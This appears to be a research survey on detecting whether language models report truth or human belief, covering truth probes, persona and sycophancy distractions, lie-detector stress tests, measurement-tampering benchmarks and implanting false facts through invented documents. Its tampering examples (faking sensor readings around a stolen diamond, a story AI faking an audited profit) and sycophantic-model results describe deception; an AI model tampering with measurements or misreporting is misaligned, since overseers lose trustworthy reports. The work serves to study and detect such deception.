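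Paul Christiano, who had set out the diamond problem with colleagues, replied to Burns that the main question is how simply a model represents truth. If a linear probe can read truth from the activations, reporting it is much simpler than calculating an answer that will look true to people. Other truth-like features would then be a minor problem. But labelled training with a penalty on complexity would probably work in that case too, so avoiding labels would not be essential. Christiano thought it more likely than not that the representation of truth would stay simple enough, at least for some time after models surpass people. He was less sure why a model would have a simple representation of claims about things that people don't understand.

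The experiments with Alice make this argument less reassuring. Simplicity favours truth over an answer that the probe would have to compute. But if the language model has already computed what a character believes, a linear probe may be able to read that belief as easily as the truth.

### Internal coherence maximization

A stronger condition than negation consistency might exclude more of the wrong features. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use one called *mutual predictability*. They look for a set of labels in which the language model can predict each label from all the others. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for the set of labelled examples $D$ with the highest value of

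$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - \mathcal{I}(D).$$

The sum measures how well the model predicts each label $y_i$ from its input $x_i$ and the other labelled examples. $\mathcal{I}(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both labelled true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Without $\mathcal{I}(D)$, giving every example the same label could score well.

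Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so the search starts with about eight random labels and adds or changes one at a time. After each change, it resolves any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers the score, which helps it escape from a poor starting point.

The researchers then trained Llama models on the labels the search had found. The table compares the accuracy of these models with that of CCS and of models trained on external labels.

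| Task | ICM (%) | Outside labels (%) | CCS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to arithmetic problems | 77.0 | 78.1 | 67.0 |
| Recognizing common misconceptions | 90.9 | 92.0 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 68.0 | 65.5 | 53.0 |
| Predicting an author's gender from a blog post | 79.7 | 80.5 | Not reported |

The outside labels were the correct answers, except in the third task, where crowd workers supplied them. Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it performed as well as one trained with high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding.

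These results are much better than those of CCS, and two of them are on tasks where people often make mistakes. The misconceptions come from TruthfulQA, whose questions many people answer wrongly, so the method did not simply reproduce popular mistakes. On the blog posts, human guesses were only 60% accurate. But somebody knew the right answer in both cases. Experts have corrected the misconceptions in writing, and those corrections may well be in the model's training data. A model whose answers matched the best available human opinion would also do well on TruthfulQA.

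Wen and colleagues state that the method can find only concepts that are already *salient*, or prominent, in the language model. They demonstrated this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The instructions did not reveal this preference, and the method did no better than guessing.

Another worry is that false beliefs can predict one another. Someone who knows a few of a conspiracy theorist's opinions can guess many of the rest. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) answers that the search starts from a model that has learned a great deal from its training text, so most coherent falsehoods score badly. This is plausible for theories that conflict with most of what people write, but the training gives little protection against a mistake that nearly all the text shares.

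### Distractions in arithmetic and politics

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of methods on data with more realistic distractions. They used arithmetic problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and asked which solution was better. They then added a distracting feature to one solution, chosen at random. The accuracy of most of the methods changed as follows.

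| Added feature | How it appeared | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The prompt reported that a professor agreed with one solution | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Punctuation | One solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | One solution was in the past or future tense | Stayed within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did the most damage because it was the feature most salient to the model. This fits the earlier experiments, in which Alice's opinion displaced the content of the reviews.

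Another test used statements from a fact-checking website, with separate, uncorrelated labels for political leaning and factual correctness. When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers were closer to the political labels, as they should be. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers were still closer to the political labels. The only exceptions were methods that combined many PCA directions into an ensemble.

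The ensembles contained 128 or 256 directions. One version reversed any direction that disagreed with the majority, and another gave more weight to directions that worked well on easy labelled comparisons between numbers. The researchers also trained a probe on both the CCS loss and these easy labels. These combinations sometimes improved the results, but none was reliable across all the tests. The easy labels probably have a limited effect because the number comparisons contain no professors or political views, so they don't penalize a probe for relying on either.

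These tests did not include ICM, but they included a procedure that uses less compute and produces labels about as accurate as ICM's. In it, a language model repeatedly labels examples using its own earlier labels. This procedure also followed political leaning instead of factual correctness, which is a reason to doubt that ICM's success on TruthfulQA would carry over to political statements.

Another experiment bears on Burns's use of uncertainty. Canavan and colleagues mixed arithmetic solutions with political value judgements, which have no objectively correct answer. A good method would give confident scores for the arithmetic and uncertain scores for the politics. The researchers' measure of relative confidence is 50% when a method's scores vary equally on both, and every method without labels for these tasks scored below 60%. This is only indirect evidence against Burns's proposal,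 which concerns questions that have an answer but are too hard for people. It does show that current methods' scores are a poor guide to whether the model encodes an answer.

The researchers could measure these failures because they had the correct labels. The methods are meant for situations where nobody has those labels, so a probe that followed political leaning could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm.

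### Truth, common belief and personas

Probes trained with labels may also fail to isolate truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) acknowledges that its probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts, because language models learn from human writing. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) instead interprets the probes as detecting the model's own belief. In its experiments, this signal helped predict whether a model would withdraw a wrong answer. There may also be no single truth direction. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) examined 16 models and found that common probing methods did not give a reliable truth direction that carried over to other data.

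Researchers can use personas to test whether a probe follows a character's beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models imitate historical figures such as Darwin. They measured how a truth probe scored false statements that the figure would have believed, for example that a substance called the luminiferous aether transmits light. On their scale, 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones. Training Llama 3.3 70B to stay in character changed its answers much more than it changed the scores of these statements. The scores rose by only 0.05 after training on 300 answers in character, and by 0.12 after a more intensive kind of character training.

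Sturgeon and colleagues also found that the direction separating statements a figure would have believed from those the figure would have rejected was almost perpendicular to the truth direction. This is good evidence that the probe was not detecting the figure's beliefs. It doesn't show that the probe was detecting truth, because educated people today also reject the aether, and a probe that tracked modern opinion would give the same scores. The researchers add that the probe may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is.

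von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested such alternatives directly. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, which answered both as ordinary assistants and as personas such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the main test, they placed the correct answer and the persona's false answer after the same persona prompt, so that a probe could not succeed by recognizing the prompt. Three further tests set truth against one other feature each: how likely the model was to give an answer, whether a persona believed it, and whether it complied with an instruction. The table gives the AUROC of three earlier probes and a new one on Llama 3.3 70B.

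| What the probe's training data contained | Same persona prompt | Truth against likelihood | Truth against persona's belief | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
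| Simple statements, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A score far below 0.5 means the probe usually ranks the false answer above the true one. All three earlier probes did fairly or very well when truth conflicted with a persona's belief, but failed badly when the true answer broke an instruction. They had learned to treat obedience as a sign of truth, probably because the two were correlated in their training data.

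The new probe passed every test. This is unsurprising for the likelihood and compliance tests, because von Klinski and colleagues chose its training data to separate truth from those features. Its score of 0.976 with the persona prompts is more informative, because its training data contained no such personas. However, the researchers kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answered correctly, so the test compares well-known facts with a persona's errors and leaves out errors that the assistant also makes.

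Passing the three tests for specific features also didn't guarantee success with the personas. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" had almost perfect scores on all three tests, but its AUROC was 0.171 when the true and false answers followed the same persona prompt.

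## Variation that separates truth from human belief

A test can separate truth from human belief only on questions that people get wrong, and somebody still has to know the right answers. Such questions are rare in ordinary data, so a probe that follows human belief can have an excellent overall score.

### Why overall accuracy hides the difference

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions with correct labels, and people are wrong about 20 of them. One feature always gives the answer that people believe. Another is a noisy signal of the truth that is right 95% of the time on every kind of question.

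| Feature | All 1,000 questions | 980 that people get right | 20 that people get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human belief | 980 (98%) | 980 | 0 |
| Noisy truth | 950 (95%) | 931 | 19 |

The truth feature beats the belief feature 19 to 0 on the examples where truth and belief disagree, but an engineer who compares overall accuracy would choose the belief feature. If the labels came from the people whose beliefs are being tracked, the belief feature would score 100%, and even a perfect truth feature would score only 98%.

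A small test can miss the difference entirely, since a random sample of 100 of these questions has about a 12% chance of containing none of the 20. Even the full set of 20 measures accuracy only roughly, because a score of 19 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%. Such a score is enough to reject the belief feature, but not to determine how reliable the other feature is.

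An invariance test can use the same 20 questions if they form a separate environment, because a belief of "yes" then always goes with the label "yes" in one environment and "no" in the other. The next table lists seven kinds of variation that could create such an environment.

| What varies | Who can supply labels | Rival it can remove | Rival that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a popular belief is true | Experts and reference works | Lay belief | Expert opinion |
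| Whether a true statement sounds plausible | Anyone who knows the fact | Plausibility | Common human belief |
| Whether the answer was known when the training data ended | Later events | Opinion at the time | The verdict of people who waited |
| How much the evaluator knows | A better-informed evaluator | The weaker evaluator's verdict | The best evaluator's verdict |
| Which character the model imitates | Experimenters, from known answers | The character's errors | What well-informed people believe |
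| Whether measurements are genuine | Experimenters who can inspect the outcome | What the measurements show | The verdict of someone who can inspect the outcome |
| Which facts the model learned | Experimenters, who invented the facts | What reference works say | What the model expects people to believe |

### Misconceptions and plausibility

Common misconceptions are the easiest source of disagreement between truth and human belief, because experts have already corrected many of them in writing. Sturgeon and colleagues used historical misconceptions in their study of role-play. For each of 15 personas, they wrote 120 false statements that the persona would have believed and 120 on the same topics that it would have rejected. All 240 are false today, so a feature that tracks truth should respond the same way to both groups.

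Their probe nearly separated truth from belief. However a persona was induced, scores held up better for the falsehoods it believed than for those it rejected. This happened for all 15 personas, both with prompting and with training on answers in character. That training raised the average score of believed falsehoods by only 0.05, to 0.43 on the probe's scale from false (0) to true (1), so they must have started at about 0.38. The probe may therefore respond partly to how widely people once held a belief, although these topics may just be harder than the statements that set the scale.

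Negation separates truth from plausibility. "Paris is not in France" is false even though "Paris" and "France" often occur together, while "Paris is not in Japan" is true even though hardly anyone would write it. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published datasets of simple statements in 2023, and von Klinski and colleagues trained probes on affirmative and negated forms of them. Negated statements are easy to label because adding "not" reverses a known answer. But people understand negation too, so a probe that follows common human belief also passes this test.

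In von Klinski and colleagues' test of truth against obedience, one question asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets and offers the answers "(13)" and "[11]", so the correct answer breaks the instruction. In the training data for their most successful probe, some prompts told the model to answer wrongly, and the model then gave the false answer more than 99% of the probability it split between the two options. The labels for these cases also come from arithmetic and simple facts, so human belief again matches the truth.

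### Questions settled after the training data ended

Tests of misconceptions have the same weakness as TruthfulQA, because the model's training data may include the corrections. Questions settled only after the model's training avoid this problem. For example, specialists may have expected a drug to work, but a trial that ended after the training may have shown that it doesn't.

However, a model can report only what it has learned or can infer. If nobody could have foreseen the trial's result, an honest reporter would also have predicted success, so its error would not be evidence of dishonesty. The useful questions are those that people had not answered but the model could have, using earlier evidence. They are hard to identify, because a wrong answer may mean either that the model lacked the right one or that the probe followed human opinion.

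The closest experiment on such questions is in *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which studied how to give models false beliefs. Some of the false claims concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as a claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. The researchers chose newsworthy real events that tended to be surprising, so the false versions often seemed more plausible to a model that had learned neither version. The unmodified model declined to answer about half of the open-ended questions.

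A plausibility feature would therefore score very low on a test of surprising events and high on a test of expected ones. Including both kinds of event and reporting the results separately would show whether the probe follows plausibility. It would not show whether the probe follows truth or the judgment of people who waited for the outcome, because that judgment agrees with every label.

### Evaluators with more or less information

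Specialists can label questions that novices get wrong, and researchers can imitate this with models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (OpenAI, 2023) used small models in place of human supervisors and trained large models on their labels. The researchers had the correct answers, so they could see whether the large models copied their supervisors' mistakes. Harris, Corra and colleagues note in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) that the large models avoided some but not all of these errors.

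Harris and colleagues propose describing the evaluator to the model. During training, each prompt describes how reliable or biased the feedback is. When the model is later used, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training, and they hope the model will adjust its answers accordingly.

In the arithmetic experiment, a 7-billion-parameter language model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The label in the prompt gave the evaluator's suggestibility, $s$, which determined the basic reward.

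| User's answer | Reward if the model says "correct" | Reward if the model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or $s$, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | $s$ | 1 |

During training, $s$ ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. Above 1, the model earned more by accepting a wrong answer (a false positive) than by correcting it. After training, the researchers set the label to 0%, which describes an evaluator who gives no credit for false agreement. They compared the method with training without labels and training with random labels.

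| Training | False-positive rate (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| No labels | 47.9 | 51.5 |
| Random labels | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| Correct labels | 21.6 | 73.8 |

The figures for the trained models are averages over nine runs that differed only in their random starting point. With correct labels, six runs learned to respond to the label and three stayed sycophantic. If the runs within each group behaved alike, the reported mean and spread imply a false-positive rate of about 11% for the successful runs and 43% for the others.

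The experiment requires less extrapolation than it may seem to. The training reward favoured correcting the user for every $s$ below 1, so the model only had to continue doing so at $s = 0$, and it never had to go beyond what the strictest evaluator in training could judge.

In their other experiment, Harris and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on labeled political articles written from four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, with no even-handed examples. They then tested the model with a new label, "UNBIASED". On 1,350 new pairs of prompts, an AI judge rated 64.8% of the responses as even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% with random labels. The model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the new label restored part of an ability it already had. The judge was closely related to the model that wrote the training articles,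 and the researchers treat the result as only an indication.

Neither experiment separates truth from the best evaluator's verdict, because people can judge both one-digit sums and political balance. A model that treats "ideal evaluator" as "the most careful human" would do equally well in both.

### Models with a character's systematic errors

Researchers can also train errors into a model, so that they know exactly where its answers differ from the truth. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 models. Each answers correctly if the prompt mentions Alice and follows a mistaken rule if it mentions Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he endorses 31 + 25 = 66. In a geography task, he places a city in the Northern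 Hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

In Alice's prompts, the answer the model is about to give always matches the correct answer, but in Bob's prompts the two can differ. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's, and in this first test scored only the questions on which the two characters disagree. An AUROC of 1 would mean that the probe always follows Alice's answer, and 0 that it always follows Bob's. Probes on the middle layers mostly followed Alice's answer, while some probes on later layers followed the answer the model was about to give.

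A harder test trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. Mallen and colleagues measured the share of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance that a probe recovered:

$$\frac{A - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{floor}}}.$$

Here $A$ is the probe's AUROC. The floor, 0.53, comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling, 0.87, comes from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best probe reached 0.79, about three quarters of the way from floor to ceiling. Across truthful and untruthful prompts in general, the best method recovered 89% of the gap.

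| Probe | Training data | Gap recovered on Bob's hard questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 75 |
| Logistic regression on single prompts | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 68 |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54 |
| PCA on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 54 |
| PCA on contrast pairs | All questions | 36 |
| CCS | All questions | 15 |

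The last two rows show that examples of disagreement alone are not enough. CCS and PCA need no answers during training, so they could also train on Bob's questions, but doing so made them much worse. Varying the wording of the prompts also reduced the share that CCS recovered on one model from 67% to about zero, while the best labelled method fell only from 87% to 83%.

Another of their methods looks for unusual patterns in the probes' outputs. After learning what is normal from Alice's easy questions, it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. It could warn a user not to trust an answer but would not reveal the right one.

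These results make it less likely that a probe has to follow whatever the model is about to output. They are weaker evidence about human beliefs, because Bob's rules are artificial and the models learned them late, mostly through small changes to their weights. When Mallen and colleagues changed all the weights instead, the best method's share fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared. The personas that von Klinski and colleagues tested in 2026 hold beliefs that occur throughout human writing, and many probes failed on them. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows, instead of using an external probe. In all these tests, well-informed people know the correct answers, so the tests don't separate truth from expert belief.

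### Tampered measurements

Disagreement can also arise when the instruments are wrong, as in the example of the diamond in the vault. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets in which several measurements indicate whether an outcome occurred. The measurements are always right in the *trusted* examples but may be wrong in the *untrusted* ones, where the learner never sees the true outcome.

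| Dataset | Outcome to detect | Measurements | Best result without true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a diamond is still in a list after a program runs | Three printed properties of the list | Four techniques beat simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story earned a required profit | Three checks by an auditor | Better than baselines, but far from perfect |
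| Text properties | Whether a text met a stated condition | Three questions about a revised version | Better than baselines, with a large gap remaining |
| Function correctness | Whether a program is correct | Test cases | No better than baselines |

In the diamond dataset, a fake positive might be a program that removes the diamond, leaves an equally hard rock in its place and changes the functions that report shine and contents. All three measurements then indicate a diamond. Roger and colleagues trained on 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted programs, and 10% of the untrusted ones were fake positives.

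Each technique's score is how often it ranked a real positive above a fake one. The measurements are the same in both cases, so a feature that only tracks them scores 0.5. Truth and the measurements always agree in the trusted data, so a technique can do better only if it favors truth over the measurements or uses some clue from the untrusted data.

One such clue comes from failed tampering. If two measurements indicate a diamond and the third doesn't, something has probably interfered with them. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to recognize these inconsistent cases and used it to look for tampering where all the measurements agreed. The probe did best on the stories and on text properties. This variation can be used without true labels, but the method relies on failed and successful attempts looking alike inside the model. The text and function datasets contain no failed attempts that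 leave strong evidence, which may explain the poorer results on them.

Training a probe only on trusted examples could be worse than guessing. On the stories, such probes scored well below 0.5, so they usually ranked the fake positives higher than the real ones. Even for the diamond, the size of the success is unclear, because Roger and colleagues call the gap to a probe trained on true labels large in one passage and small in another. They also used fixed examples, so no AI had learned to make its tampering look normal. The true labels came from running the programs or asking GPT-4, so a probe would also pass if it predicted the verdict of someone with the same access.

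### False facts implanted by training

Experimenters can also change what a model believes. For each of 24 false facts, Slocum and colleagues separately trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents about it. One false fact was that cakes normally bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. After this training, an honest reporter should answer 450 °F, because honesty means reporting what the model believes, while a feature that followed the real world would still give 350 °F.

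Standard truth probes usually classified the implanted false claim as true and the real fact as false, except when the claim was as implausible as a new law of gravity. Prompts that asserted the false claim had a similar effect on the probes, although the prompted models often abandoned the claim when challenged. The probes may therefore respond to what the prompt asserts as well as to lasting belief.

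Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes on a smaller model, using examples of implanted falsehoods on other topics. These probes classified most of the implanted facts as false, but they missed all the claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about recent events before then. The probes therefore could not distinguish the most plausible falsehoods from the model's knowledge.

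Implanting each fact separately takes a lot of compute. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to accept any fact inside a special tag in its prompt. They measured how often it acted on a new false fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The model abandoned the false fact when challenged more often than one trained on a single fact, but the method could produce thousands of disagreements without a separate training run for each.

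The invented documents are news articles and textbook passages whose writers all accept the false fact, so the model probably also learns that people believe it. A feature for human opinion would then change along with the model's own belief, which makes the two hard to separate.

A better design would implant a fact together with a widespread mistake about it. The documents might describe a bridge with a hidden crack that every inspector had missed. An honest reporter would mention the crack, but an evaluation simulator that imitated the inspectors would not. The experimenters could label the case because they invented the crack. This design would not rule out a feature that reports whatever the documents state.

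### Four candidates and four question sets

The next example combines several levels of knowledge. Each row is a set of 100 similar questions. The best evaluator is a group of experts with laboratory tests and all other available evidence.

| Typical question | Source of label | Truth | Lay belief | Expert belief | Best evaluator's verdict | Rivals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Paris in France? | Anyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
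| Do people use only a tenth of their brains? | Experts | No | Yes | No | No | Lay belief |
| Does this patient, whose rash looks like an allergy, have measles? | Laboratory test | Yes | No | No | Yes | Lay and expert belief |
| Is the diamond safe after undetectable tampering? | Nobody | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | None, because there is no label |

Lay belief matches the labels on 100 of the 300 labelled questions, expert belief on 200, and both truth and the best evaluator's verdict on all 300. On the fourth set, truth would match 100 labels and the best evaluator's verdict none, but no one can label that set. If a new instrument detected the tampering in some of its questions, those questions would move into the third set, but the best evaluator would then judge them correctly too.

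### Questions beyond human knowledge

Collin Burns's uncertainty test tries to avoid needing labels on the last set by looking for a feature that is confident where people would be unsure. But confidence alone is a poor guide to which feature tracks truth and which tracks human belief. Suppose that, on 100 questions beyond human knowledge, a person would be unsure about 60 and 95% sure of a wrong answer to the other 40. A model that confidently gave correct answers to 40 questions and was uncertain about the other 60 could have exactly the same distribution of confidence.

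It helps to restrict the test to the 60 questions that people admit they can't answer, although an overconfident persona could still pass. If the model can't answer those questions either, its own belief will also be near 50–50 and the test will find nothing.

A trained reporter could also avoid looking unsure by using the random-seed strategy described earlier to pick a confident answer. Some entrants in the Alignment Research Center's competition therefore proposed checking whether a reporter could easily be adapted to predict human behaviour, including people's answers to questions they were unsure about. The Center objected that training could produce a scrambled simulator, which contains a model of human reasoning in a form that nobody could reuse. This is a worst case, and no experiment shows that ordinary training would produce such a simulator.

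The test is therefore most useful for narrowing a list of candidates. It can rule out the feature that represents what a cautious, ordinary person believes, but it gives no reason to trust the answers of whichever confident feature remains.

### From weaker evaluators to the strongest

Even if no labelled set can separate truth from the best evaluator's verdict, a probe's success where weaker evaluators are wrong might still predict its success where the best one is wrong. A probe that is right where novices fail, and then where experts fail, may seem likely to be right where everyone fails.

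Passing the tests supports this conclusion less than it appears to. Suppose an engineer initially gives a 40% chance that a probe follows lay belief, 30% that it follows the best evaluator's verdict and 30% that it follows the truth. The probe then answers every question in the second set correctly, which rules out lay belief and raises the other two chances to 50% each. Truth is more probable than before, but still only as probable as the best evaluator's verdict, because the probe would give the same answers in either case.

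Evidence about how training generalizes could change those odds. Researchers could repeatedly hide the strongest evaluator, train a probe on labels from the weaker ones, and check which answers it gives where the hidden evaluator disagrees with them. If probes were usually right where the strongest evaluator used in training was wrong, that would suggest that they tend to learn truth rather than the judgment that produced the labels.

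Mallen and colleagues offer some support, since their probes recovered most of the gap on questions harder than any with labels, and recovered more of it when the underlying model was more capable. But the easy questions in their study were labeled with correct answers, not with the judgments of an evaluator who would have failed on the hard ones. The three failed runs in Harris and colleagues' study show that the same method can generalize differently by chance, so a single success is weak evidence that the method will work on the next model.

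A larger difficulty is that every experiment of this kind uses questions that somebody can answer. People have usually written about the answers, so a probe's success on these questions is only weak evidence that it would work on facts nobody understands. The argument is therefore reasonable for longer sums or larger programs of a familiar kind, where the model applies the same knowledge to harder cases, but it is weak for a plan that no human can understand, which is where people would most need truthful reports.

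### What to report

Since each test removes only certain rivals, a reader needs to know which ones it covered. A report of such a test should state:

- **The rivals considered.** These might include lay belief, expert belief, plausibility, obedience, a persona's opinion and the model's upcoming answer. "Human belief" is too vague unless the report says whose belief it means and what information those people had.
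- **The size of each disagreement set.** The report should give the number of questions on which each rival differs from the truth, with the probe's score on those questions alone. If training runs vary, it should also give the score of each run.
- **The source of the labels.** A reader should be able to tell whether a label came from experts, a measurement, a later event or the experimenters' own invention, and whether the model could have read the answer during training.
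- **The ties left.** The report should name the rivals that agree with every label, including the verdict of whoever supplied the labels.

For the first worked example, the entry would list lay belief as the rival, which disagrees with truth on 20 of 1,000 questions. The noisy truth feature scores 19 out of 20 on those questions. The labels come from experts, so the test still can't separate truth from expert belief.
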